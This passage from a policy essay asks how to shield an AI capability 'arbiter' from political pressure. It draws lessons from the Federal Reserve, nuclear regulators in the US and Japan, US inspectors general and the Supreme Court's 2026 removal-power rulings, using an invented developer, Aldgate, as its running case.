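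So far the pressure has not produced lower rates. Warsh said in July that the Federal Reserve would stay independent and bring inflation down. According to NDTV Profit's *'Now We Should Lower Interest Rates,' Trump Says After Warsh Call* (2026), it raised rates in September and held them at 3.75% to 4% in October, with inflation at about 3.7% by one report. Markets expected another rise at the 8–9 December meeting. Trump has said Warsh should have voted against the September increase.

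The Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates has 12 voting members, five of them presidents of regional reserve banks, so a new chairman cannot cut rates alone. But outsiders can't see all the pressure on him. After a call with Fed chair Kevin Warsh on 3 December, Trump repeated that rates should fall. The Straits Times' *Trump says Fed chair Kevin Warsh called him* (2026) notes that earlier calls Trump had revealed did not appear in Warsh's published calendars. Warsh's predecessor, Jerome Powell, had disclosed several of his meetings with Trump and described what they discussed. An AI arbiter's members would need a legal duty to log such contacts, because voluntary disclosure can stop when a new chairman takes over.

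### The democratic objection and Paul Tucker's conditions

Voters who dislike high interest rates can't remove the people who set them. Andrew Jackson made this complaint popular in 1832, when he vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States. The president appointed only five of its 25 directors, and private shareholders chose the rest. Jackson said he would not "make the rich richer and the potent more powerful", and easily won re-election. The country then went without a central bank for about 80 years and suffered repeated financial panics.

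The panics do not resolve the democratic complaint. Fighting inflation harms some people and helps others, because those who lose their jobs in a recession rarely have savings to protect. Debelle and Fischer argue that a central bank isolated from political pressure should not make this trade-off alone, and that it needs a clear mandate and must be accountable for its results.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tries to say when delegation is legitimate in *Unelected Power* (2018). He would let a legislature hand a policy to an independent agency only if:

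- the legislature can state the goal clearly enough to monitor it;
- the public's preferences are reasonably settled;
- elected leaders have trouble keeping their promises in that field;
- the agency's tools are likely to work, and outside experts can judge its performance;
- the agency would not have to make big choices about values, or about who gains and who loses.

Tucker also says the law should specify the agency's powers and procedures, the agency should publish the principles it follows, and everyone should know in advance what happens in an emergency the mandate does not cover.

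A capability trigger easily passes the test about promises. A government may sincerely promise to use a step-in power only against dangerous models, but be tempted to break that promise when a company with a hostile owner nears the threshold. Developers who foresee this may hide results or move work abroad. An arbiter would make the government's promise believable, as a central bank does for a promise to control inflation.

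A central bank's goal is harder to copy for AI. A statistics office outside the central bank publishes inflation every month, and anyone can compare it with the 2% target. AI capability has no agreed measure, as METR's three very different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Mistakes may also stay hidden. If a central bank keeps rates too low, the mistake shows up in prices within a year or two, but if the government shuts down a model, no one can find out whether it would have done any harm.

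Central banks also get more practice than an arbiter of takeovers would. The Federal Reserve's committee normally meets eight times a year, and after decades of votes and minutes, an odd decision stands out. An arbiter of takeovers might make one important decision in ten years, with no record to compare it against. It could build a record by publishing findings on every leading model, including those far below the threshold. Outside experts could then check its methods, and they would easily notice if it suddenly changed them in Aldgate's case.

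Interfering with a central bank can also raise government borrowing costs, which leaders notice. If investors expect a president to force rates down, they tend to demand more interest on long-term government bonds. A leader who pressured AI testers would face no such penalty, and competitors' shares might even rise if he put Aldgate under supervision. Posen's work suggests that this difference matters a great deal, because independence lasts where an organised group defends it. He expects weaker support from banks that the central bank regulates. AI developers would all be subject to their arbiter, so they may also be unreliable defenders, although after the shutdown in June some may prefer the arbiter to the commerce secretary. Hospitals, banks and other customers that depend on the models might be better allies if someone organised them.

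A takeover most clearly fails the condition about values. Putting a private company under state control transfers power to whoever appoints the supervisor, and the public has not settled how much danger would justify that. By Tucker's standard, scientists could decide whether the model meets a threshold that legislators wrote, but someone voters can remove should decide whether to take over the company. Under such a law, the minister could not act without the scientists' finding, and would have to publicly defend a decision not to act on it. A short pause in a model's release transfers much less power, so a legislature could more easily justify letting the finding trigger it automatically.

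## Nuclear regulators: separating the safety decision from promotion

A nuclear regulator's job is closer to an AI arbiter's than a central bank's is. The regulator judges whether a particular reactor is safe enough to run, and it can order the owner to shut it down. Governments have also learned from nuclear power that whoever judges safety should not be responsible for promoting the industry.

### One agency with two jobs

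In the United States, a 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened on 19 January 1975. According to the NRC's *Our History*, critics had argued throughout the 1960s that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak, and by 1974 even supporters of nuclear power wanted to separate the two duties. The development work went to a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

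The AEC's budget favored promoting nuclear power over regulating it. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) reported that in 1969, $9 million of the $239 million for civilian reactors, or 3.8%, went to regulating them. By 1974 the share had risen to 14%. The regulators made up 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff and had a single laboratory, while the AEC as a whole had technical facilities worth $9.7 billion. The development side managed reactor safety research, which outside contractors carried out, mostly in AEC facilities.

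President Nixon's administration had proposed moving development to a new agency but leaving regulation organised as before. The regulators would still have had to use the developers' staff or outside contractors for research. The committee thought this would leave the separation incomplete. It gave the new commission its own research office and guaranteed it access to the development agency's information and laboratories. It also required companies and their employees to report defects promptly.

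An AI testing office could be in the same position as the AEC's regulators if it relied on computing power from the companies it tested, of the kind Anthropic offered in June. The office would need enough computing power of its own to keep testing if a company withdrew its offer.

Other governments later accepted this principle in the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Experts drafted the treaty between 1992 and 1994 in response to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and it took effect on 24 October 1996, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. Article 8, which the Red Cross federation IFRC (2020) reproduces, requires "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. It also requires governments to give the regulator enough authority, expertise, money and staff. But it sets no rules on who appoints regulators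 or when a leader may dismiss them, so a country could comply and still leave its regulators exposed to political pressure.

### From an inspection to a shutdown

A regulator's power to shut down a reactor is based on the licence. Article 7 of the convention (as published on CyLaw, a Cypriot legal database) requires countries to ban nuclear plants from operating without a licence, to inspect the plants, and to enforce the licence's terms, including by suspending or revoking the licence.

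American licences contain detailed operating limits, many of which require a shutdown without any order from the NRC. For instance, if a backup generator fails and the company can't repair it within a set time, the company must shut the reactor down. The NRC made the difficult judgement when it approved the limit, before anyone knew which company would break it.

For problems that the limits don't cover, the NRC relies heavily on resident inspectors, its own employees who work at the plant. They can watch the control room, read the logs and see repairs. NRC staff grade each finding by its importance for safety, from green for the least serious through white and yellow to red. Serious findings lead to more inspections and, if the company's performance becomes unacceptable, a shutdown. In an urgent case the NRC can skip these stages and issue an order that takes effect immediately. The company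 may ask for a hearing, but normally has to obey in the meantime.

In March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The NRC kept the plant closed for about two years, even though there had been no accident. It could act against the owner's wishes because it had its own evidence and the power to suspend the plant's licence. The owner also couldn't retaliate by withholding money, because federal law requires nuclear companies to pay fees that cover most of the NRC's budget.

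The law also offers some protection from the government. Stein points out in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that only the commissioners can issue a reactor licence, and neither their staff nor the president can do it for them. The commissioners also can't refuse a licence to a reactor that meets the requirements. A similar rule would help the invented developer Aldgate, since an arbiter could not withhold a clean result to please a hostile minister.

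Even a regulator with all these powers may hesitate to use them. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner wanted to wait until the next refuelling, and the NRC let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company money.

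Davis-Besse is a mild example of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture can happen without bribery, because the company usually knows more about its plant than the regulator does and may be the next employer of the regulator's staff. Officials who deal with the company's engineers every week can also start to see a shutdown mainly as the company would. In a capability trigger, capture would mostly lead to suppression, because developers rarely want the government to find their own models dangerous. It could also lead to a false declaration if a rival had captured the arbiter.

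### Japan before and after Fukushima

Before the 2011 disaster at Fukushima, Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power (World Nuclear News, *New Japanese regulator takes over*). A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office set safety policy and supervised the agency.

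On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out the power that cooled its reactors, three of which melted down. A parliamentary inquiry reported in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the industry had captured its regulators. It found that regulators would ask the companies what they intended before introducing a new rule. In one case, the Nuclear Safety Commission told the companies that they need not plan for a long loss of all power, the kind of failure that later destroyed the reactors, and then asked them to write the justification.

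Separation from the trade ministry was not enough to protect the commission, which depended on the companies for the reasoning behind its own rules. A regulator that does this can be captured whichever department it is in. An AI arbiter would face a similar risk if it asked developers to explain why a test was unnecessary and lacked the staff to check their answer.

Parliament replaced both bodies in 2012 with a five-member Nuclear Regulation Authority under the environment ministry. The governing party had proposed a weaker version, and the opposition Liberal Democrats and Komeito rewrote the bill to make the new body more independent, according to Sawada's *Easy Establishment of Japan’s Nuclear Regulatory Agency Won’t Be Permitted* (2012). Opposition parties have a reason to want an independent regulator, because they are subject to decisions made under another party's government.

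The founding law of Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012) gives members five-year terms and requires them to exercise their powers independently. Nobody who works for a nuclear company may serve, and members must follow published rules on donations from the industry. The prime minister needs the consent of both houses of parliament to appoint a member or to dismiss one for incapacity, breach of duty or misconduct, and must hear the authority's opinion before such a dismissal. The American protection is weaker, because a president has never needed the Senate's agreement to remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

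The law also lets the prime minister fill seats while parliament is closed, as long as he seeks its consent afterwards. The authority began work on 19 September 2012 without parliament's approval of any of its five members (Yurman 2012, *Japan launches nuclear safety agency*). Its first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, nevertheless announced that no reactor would restart until the authority had written and applied new safety rules. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because of a possible active fault beneath it, its first refusal under those rules. The government wanted more reactors running at the time, so the refusal is some evidence that the authority is independent in practice, although one refusal in 12 years is a small sample.

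### The pressure on the NRC since 2025

The Department of Energy and the NRC are separate agencies, but the president appoints the leaders of both. If the president wants to promote nuclear power, the 1974 split protects the NRC much less. In February 2025, President Trump signed an order requiring independent agencies, including the NRC, to send their regulatory decisions to the White House before making them final, as Stein describes.

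His order of 23 May 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), went further. It made "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety" part of the NRC's mission. It told the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, cut staff, and reduce its expert safety committee to the legal minimum. The NRC also had to set deadlines of 18 months for deciding on a new reactor and one year for deciding whether to extend an existing reactor's operation. The NRC can charge an applicant for a review only up to a fixed cap.

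Trump argues that the order was needed because the NRC had become far too slow and cautious. Of the reactors the country authorised between 1954 and 1978, he says, 133 were completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. He says that charging applicants by the hour rewards delay, and that the NRC ignored the risks of other energy sources, such as pollution. He could also cite Congress, which in 2024 told the NRC to license efficiently and not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily.

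There is good evidence that the commissioners were slow. Stein, who works at the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, calculates that since 2019 they took an average of 270 days to vote on staff proposals. Their own procedures allowed between 18 and 60 days, and they met the limit only 20% of the time. The reactor count is weaker evidence against the regulator. The 1974 Senate report cited a forecast of 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but electricity demand then grew more slowly than planners had expected and construction costs soared.

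Part of the May order concerns science rather than speed. Regulators usually assume that any dose of radiation carries a risk proportional to its size, and so expect companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The order declares this approach flawed and tells the NRC to reconsider it. The NRC's own history describes the danger of low doses as an open and often controversial question. A president could likewise declare an AI arbiter's main test unsound and then ask the arbiter to review it.

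In June 2025, the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. The law allowed removal for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Hanson said that Trump had given no cause. If Trump thought Hanson was too slow, he could have accused him of inefficiency and let a court examine his voting record. The Supreme Court has since ruled that presidents may dismiss such commissioners at will, so the next president will not need to give a cause.

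Soon afterwards, an official from Trump's cost-cutting team, DOGE, reportedly said he expected the NRC to "rubberstamp" reactor designs that the Department of Energy had already approved. That would return much of the safety decision to an agency that promotes nuclear power. Stein warns against pressure to approve unsafe projects, but he argues that the NRC has never been wholly independent. Presidents have long chosen commissioners to make rules stricter or looser, and the White House reviews the NRC's budget. He adds that three commissioners must vote before the NRC can act, so when only three seats are filled, any one commissioner can block a decision by not voting. A president can create that situation by leaving seats empty.

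The changes continued in 2026 under a new chairman, Ho Nieh:

- In February the NRC announced that it would merge its licensing and inspection teams, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). Supporters expect better coordination, but inspectors may find it harder to criticise a plant that their own team approved.
- In March it approved an optional set of licensing rules for advanced reactors that leaves out the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable". The NRC said its general radiation standards were sufficient, as Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, reports.
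- In October it let applicants reuse safety data from reactors that the energy and defence departments had tested. The NRC insists that it will still review each application independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Opponents replied that some of the data may be classified, which would prevent outsiders from checking it.
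- In November it set strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents challenge a licence. It dropped a proposal to limit representation by people who are not lawyers, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).
- Later that month it narrowed the work of its expert safety committee, which would no longer automatically review licence renewals. The committee would also lose the right to propose a new rule and get an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

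Most of these changes have a reasonable defence. An applicant shouldn't have to repeat a good test because a different department ran it, and a deadline can stop an agency from ending a project by delaying it. The combined effect of the changes depends largely on whether the NRC has enough experienced staff to do a careful review in the time allowed. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing "the very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Even if nobody tells a reviewer what to conclude, he has good reason to stop asking questions when he is tired, has a deadline and works for an agency that can collect no more fees for the review.

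### A testing office inside a commerce department

CAISI is in a similar position to the AEC's regulators, because it sits within the Commerce Department, which also helps American companies sell their products abroad. If CAISI's testers found a leading model dangerous, they would create a problem for their own secretary. Applying Article 8's principle would mean moving them to a different department. The Great American AI Act proposed moving CAISI out of NIST but keeping it in Commerce, which would not remove the conflict.

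The June order against Anthropic shows the limits of the argument for separating safety from promotion, because it came from the department that is supposed to promote the industry. A department can want the industry to grow and still act against one company, particularly if the president dislikes that company or its competitors would gain. Separation mainly prevents suppression, so the arbiter would also need protection from the president and from Aldgate's rivals to prevent a false declaration against Aldgate.

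Reactor regulators also have much better evidence. They can estimate the chance of an accident from decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail. A reactor of a familiar design behaves much as it did last year, but an AI developer may replace its leading model within months, and the new model's abilities can make last year's tests useless. An AI arbiter would therefore have to change its methods far more often than the NRC does, which would give a leader more chances to influence them.

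There is also no general licence for an AI arbiter to suspend. A new reactor can't run until the NRC approves it, so delay hurts the company. An American developer can usually release a model unless someone stops it, so a government that wants to suppress a finding only has to wait. Licensing would reverse this, and would give the arbiter regular practice and a right to inspect. But it would also let a hostile government delay Aldgate's models without declaring them dangerous. Deadlines like those in Trump's order would be a sensible protection, provided the arbiter had the staff to meet them.

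Shutting down a reactor is different from taking it over. The owner of a closed reactor still has the plant, which cannot be copied as an AI model can. Section 108 of the US Atomic Energy Act does allow the government to take over a licensed plant, but the conditions are much stricter than for a shutdown. Congress must first declare a war or national emergency. The NRC may then order the plant's operation if it finds this necessary for the country's defence and security, and the government must pay the owner just compensation. Now that a president can dismiss the commissioners at will, the requirement for a declaration by Congress is probably a stronger protection than the requirement for an NRC finding.

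## Inspectors general: a finding that sets off a legal duty

American inspectors general work inside federal departments and agencies, where they audit spending, investigate fraud and abuse, and report the results to the agency's head and to Congress. Unlike a nuclear regulator, they cannot shut anything down, but at least one of their findings creates a legal duty. If the inspector general for the intelligence agencies finds that an employee's complaint is urgent and credible, the director of national intelligence must send it to Congress within seven days. In 2019 the inspector general made this finding about a complaint concerning the president. The rule resembles a capability trigger because a specialist's finding obliges a political appointee to act, though only by passing on information.

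### Access to everything, command over nothing

Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978, after Watergate created a demand for independent auditors inside the departments. Under the U.S. Code, the heads of most agencies may not stop an inspector general from starting or finishing an investigation, or from issuing a subpoena. A separate statute, passed in 2010, gives the intelligence community's inspector general slightly weaker protection. PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* reproduces the current text, which lets the Director of National Intelligence halt an investigation to protect vital national security interests. The director must then explain the decision to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days, and the inspector general may send them a reply.

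The same statute gives the inspector general direct access to all records about the programmes he oversees, and officials cannot refuse a request merely because a document is secret. He cannot subpoena another federal agency, but twice a year he must certify to Congress whether he had full access. CAISI needs developers' consent for access and has no duty to tell Congress when a developer refuses.

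Inspectors general can only "recommend corrective action" when they find a problem. If they could give orders, they would soon be auditing the results of their own decisions. They would also be taking those decisions away from officials whom the president, and indirectly the voters, can hold responsible. They have influence because the members of Congress who control their agencies' budgets read their reports.

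Inspectors general are least protected against dismissal. Ronald Reagan removed the ones he inherited in 1981, and the controversy faded once Congress approved of his nominees (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Since 2008 a president has had to give Congress 30 days' notice of a removal, but the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* found no limit on the reasons a president could give. The Postal Service's inspector general is much safer, because removal requires cause and the agreement of seven of the nine postal governors (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

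### The complaint of August 2019

On 12 August 2019 an intelligence employee sent a complaint to Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general. The employee had heard from White House officials that President Trump had pressed a foreign leader to help his re-election campaign. The Office of Legal Counsel's original memorandum of 3 September 2019 places this in a telephone call with Ukraine's president on 25 July.

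Atkinson had 14 days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible. He saw some signs that the employee favoured a rival candidate, but still found the complaint credible. On 26 August, the last day allowed, he sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, as an "urgent concern". Maguire therefore had until 2 September to forward it to Congress.

Maguire's general counsel instead asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions federal agencies treat as binding, whether he had to forward it at all. The office said no. It published its reasons three weeks later in an unclassified version, *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019). They turn on the definition of an urgent concern, which at the time covered serious abuses "relating to the funding, administration, or operation of an intelligence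 activity" under the director's authority. The argument runs as follows:

1. An "intelligence activity" is something that the intelligence agencies do, such as gathering information or catching spies. Other parts of the same body of law use the phrase in this way.
2. The president does not belong to the intelligence community, and his call was diplomacy.
3. Atkinson had replied that the director leads the agencies that guard against foreign interference in elections. But an inspector general may only check how well an agency does its job, and may not do the job himself. The office cited a 2001 case in which a court ruled against the Transportation Department's inspector general for joining a routine agency investigation.
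4. Each step in the procedure depends on the one before. If the complaint was not an urgent concern, the seven-day duty never began.

The office referred the complaint to the Justice Department's own Criminal Division, which decided to take no further action.

This is a defensible reading of the words. The call was not an intelligence operation, and Atkinson's theory would have let him report almost anything that might expose an official to foreign pressure. Dozens of inspectors general nevertheless signed a letter calling the opinion "wrong as a matter of law and policy", Law & Crime reported. They asked the office to withdraw or change it and warned of a "chilling effect" on future whistleblowers, according to Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019). The Office of Legal Counsel (2019) refused on 25 October.

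Whichever side read the statute correctly, the wrong people made the final decision. The lawyers who decided that Congress need not see a complaint about the president worked for a department whose leaders he could dismiss. They did not dispute Atkinson's finding that the complaint was credible, and had no need to, because they had changed what a finding had to be about to trigger the legal duty.

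The complaint came out because Atkinson could talk to Congress himself. On 9 September he wrote to the leaders of the House intelligence committee that he had received it (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). He did not describe the allegations, but once the committee knew that a complaint existed and that the deadline had passed, Maguire could no longer withhold it quietly. The administration released a redacted version on 25 September (McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan, 2019), about three weeks after the statutory deadline.

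These three Republican members of the House also wrote to Atkinson, objecting that every allegation came from press reports, speculation or second-hand knowledge. Years later, the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, accused him of putting "political motivations over the truth" (ODNI's *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*). A credibility finding made in 14 days is bound to be provisional, and it required only that members of Congress read the complaint. But reports can have large political effects. The House impeached Trump in December 2019, and the Senate acquitted him the following February.

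On 3 April 2020 Trump notified Congress that he was removing Atkinson because he had lost confidence in him. The 30 days' notice gave Congress time to object, but Atkinson could not work during it because Trump put him on leave immediately. Trump removed or replaced two permanent and two acting inspectors general within two months that spring, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* (2021).

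### The repairs of 2022

Congress passed two sets of amendments in 2022, and most of them answer something that had gone wrong in 2019 or 2020.

| What went wrong | The amendment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department lawyers decided what counted as an urgent concern | Within the executive branch, only the inspector general decides this | The statute rules out judicial review, so a court would probably not enforce the duty |
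| The definition covered only activities under the director's authority | It covers any federal intelligence activity that is a matter of national security | The complaint must still relate to an intelligence activity |
| "Lost confidence" was enough of a reason for dismissal | The president must give "detailed and case-specific reasons" 30 days before | No reason is off limits |
| The president put Atkinson on leave during the notice period | He may do this only if he determines that the inspector general's presence is a threat | The president makes that determination himself |
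| An outsider could become acting inspector general | The deputy takes over, or the president picks someone from an inspector general's office | The president still nominates the permanent successor |

The first of these amendments matters most for AI. Widening the definition would not have defeated the Justice Department's argument in 2019, because its lawyers could still have said that the call was not an intelligence activity. Under the first of the amendments, their opinion would have had no legal bearing on whether the complaint was urgent. They might still have argued that Congress cannot force officials to hand over classified material, a constitutional doubt that the 2019 opinion mentions but does not rely on.

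### A complaint that took nine months

A complaint against Gabbard exposed a gap that the amendments had left. An employee filed it in May 2025, alleging that she had withheld classified information for political purposes. The acting inspector general, who had served since the Biden administration, judged it not credible, so the seven-day duty did not apply. The law then lets an employee go directly to the congressional committees, but only after getting the director's instructions on how to do so securely. Gabbard therefore controlled a step in the procedure for a complaint about herself, and the statute set no deadline for that step.

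The inspector general's office asked for the instructions "at least monthly" from June, according to a CNN report carried by KION. Christopher Fox became inspector general in October and kept asking. Gabbard told him in December that she had not known about the problem. Fox blamed the delay on the complexity of the classified material, the government shutdown and the change of inspector general, in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for 'political purposes'*. Eight senior members of Congress saw a heavily redacted version of the complaint on 2 February 2026.

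Three weeks later two of them, both Democrats, wrote that the employee still had no instructions for meeting the full committees. They also objected that Gabbard's office was citing executive privilege, a president's right to keep certain communications secret, to withhold the intelligence report behind the complaint (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026)). PBS News reported that Gabbard's office denied holding anything up and called the complaint baseless. Even if the complaint was baseless, the law gave the employee a way to reach Congress, and the nine-month wait made that right nearly useless, whether or not anyone intended the delay.

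### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two cabinet departments. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to an Associated Press story (*Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*, AM 920 The Answer). The agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to computers and buildings. Trump had not given Congress the 30 days' notice or the case-specific reasons that the law required.

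Trump could easily have complied by writing 17 letters with a paragraph of reasons in each, waiting until late February, and then dismissing the same people. Perhaps he didn't think the requirement was constitutional. Eric Soskin, a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, made that case to the court in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025). He argued that the Constitution lets presidents dismiss officials at will by default, and that the narrow exceptions do not cover inspectors general.

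Eight of the 17 sued. On 24 September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it obvious that Trump had violated the Act, but she refused to reinstate them. Courts normally order reinstatement only to prevent harm that money cannot repair, and she did not think losing 30 days of work qualified, as Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports. She also reasoned that Trump could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. She put off deciding whether the Act is constitutional and whether they could get other remedies, such as back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided a related case on dismissals. By late July 2026, after that decision, the parties were preparing to ask for a ruling without a trial, and the eight had not yet received any remedy, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

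Her reasoning shows why a notice requirement is weak protection. It guarantees only a delay, so a court can restore only that delay. By the time a judge rules, the delay would have ended anyway and a successor may be in the job. Between March and May 2025, while the case was pending, Trump nominated replacements for four of the eight. He chose Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, for the Labor Department, although the law requires presidents to choose inspectors general without regard to political affiliation.

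The dismissals also differed from Atkinson's in their timing. Atkinson lost his job after making a particular finding, and anyone could connect the two. The inspectors general dismissed in January 2025 had not yet examined anything the new administration had done, so nobody can point to a report that their dismissal prevented.

The administration has since put pressure on the system in other ways. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that trains inspectors general and runs their shared websites, some of which went offline. It later released part of the money. The law requires the intelligence inspector general's budget request to reach Congress with any comments he has on the amount proposed. This lets legislators see a proposed cut, but it does not help if officials withhold money that Congress has already approved. A Defense Department memorandum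 of 30 September 2025 changed how the department's inspectors general run administrative investigations, with timeliness and due process as its stated aims. House Oversight Democrats objected in a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth.

Presidents can also choose who receives the findings. In June 2026 Trump made William Pulte, the housing official who had accused Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud, acting director of national intelligence in Gabbard's place (Townhall's *Federal Court Block Trump Administration DEI Firings* (2026)). While he held the post, any urgent concern had to go through his office to reach Congress.

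### A reporting duty in an AI law

Suppose a law required the minister to send the legislature any finding about a model from Aldgate, the invented developer, within seven days. The minister could no longer safely suppress a finding by doing nothing, because that would breach a deadline that other people could check. A power to decide doesn't have this effect. If scientists could order supervision of Aldgate themselves, a leader who controlled them could have them delay the decision indefinitely, and nobody outside would know there was anything to decide.

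A duty to report also avoids most of the democratic objection to unelected experts, because politicians, including the leader's opponents, still make the decision. The standard of proof can be as low as it is for the EU panel's alerts, so it would be enough to judge within two weeks that a claim "appears credible".

The duty is less useful against a false declaration, because the report is only advice and cannot stop a minister who already has the power to act. But a report that Aldgate's model is below the threshold would give the company's lawyers a document to show a judge, which Anthropic did not have in June 2026. A legislature controlled by the minister's own party might ignore the report, and secrecy rules might keep it from everyone else.

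The rereading of "urgent concern" is a warning for anyone drafting the threshold. "Intelligence activity" is fairly precise compared with "autonomous" or "without human guidance", yet government lawyers still interpreted it in a way that removed the duty. A law could copy the 2022 repair and let only the arbiter decide what the words cover, but the arbiter could then interpret them too broadly, as Atkinson's critics say he did. That is tolerable when the result is a letter to a committee, but if the finding also allowed a takeover, a court would need to be able to check the arbiter's interpretation.

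Maguire and Gabbard could both hold up a complaint because the law routed it through them. An AI arbiter should be able to send its findings directly to the legislature, with a copy to the minister. Any step that needs the minister's help, such as clearing secret material, should have a deadline, after which the arbiter sends the finding anyway.

Stopping a leader from replacing the arbiter is harder. It would help if a deputy automatically took over, since the leader could not immediately install a loyalist. It would also help to test each leading model on a fixed date and send the results to the legislature the day they are ready. A leader who wanted to prevent a finding about Aldgate would then have to dismiss the testers before knowing what they would find, and people would notice because the test date was already public.

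## What American law still allows after Trump v. Slaughter

To stop a president from replacing people like Aldgate's testers, Congress used to put a commission in charge and let the president dismiss its members only for cause. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended this standard protection for nearly every body that enforces federal law against private companies. Congress can still protect an AI arbiter from the president or give its findings legal force, but it will struggle to do both.

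### The rule in Slaughter and the exception in Cook

The commission model rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law let a president dismiss a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt gave no such reason. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It called the FTC's work mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", which meant that commissioners answered to Congress and the courts. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same plan, including the NRC.

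In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the same commission, telling her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices sided with him and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss, for any reason, officials who use that power on his behalf. Roberts also argued that when one person is in charge, voters know whom to blame and whom to vote out.

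Under the Court's test, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. The FTC does this by writing binding rules, investigating companies, deciding cases against them in-house, and suing them in court. Roberts left room for removal protection at a body with no executive power, and cited an earlier case about powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress legislate. He did not decide whether judges of specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court can keep their protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that he also did not address "inferior officers", who work under another appointee's supervision.

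Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, pointed out that the Constitution never mentions dismissal and that more than a dozen presidents had accepted independent commissions. She warned that a president could now use such agencies to punish his enemies and reward his friends. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, shared some of this worry. He wrote that a business out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, but perhaps not a new rule from a second and a prosecution by a third as well. A president could therefore do a good deal of harm to the invented developer Aldgate even without an AI law.

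On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court held that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors. Roberts wrote this opinion too and based it on history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress created the Bank of North America, whose directors answered only to private shareholders. The First Bank of the United States followed in 1791 on a similar plan. Alexander Hamilton wanted it under private direction because he thought that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin its credit. Roberts concluded that the Federal Reserve could have this kind of independence because the founders had accepted it for a central bank.

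Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls the contrast between the two rulings jarring and the history faulty. Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should qualify for an exception. The Federal Reserve's exception is narrow, and Congress could not use it by moving AI testing into the central bank, because Roberts wrote in a footnote that he was not approving new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) says that the Federal Reserve is the only exception so far and that courts may look for founding-era precedents when they consider others.

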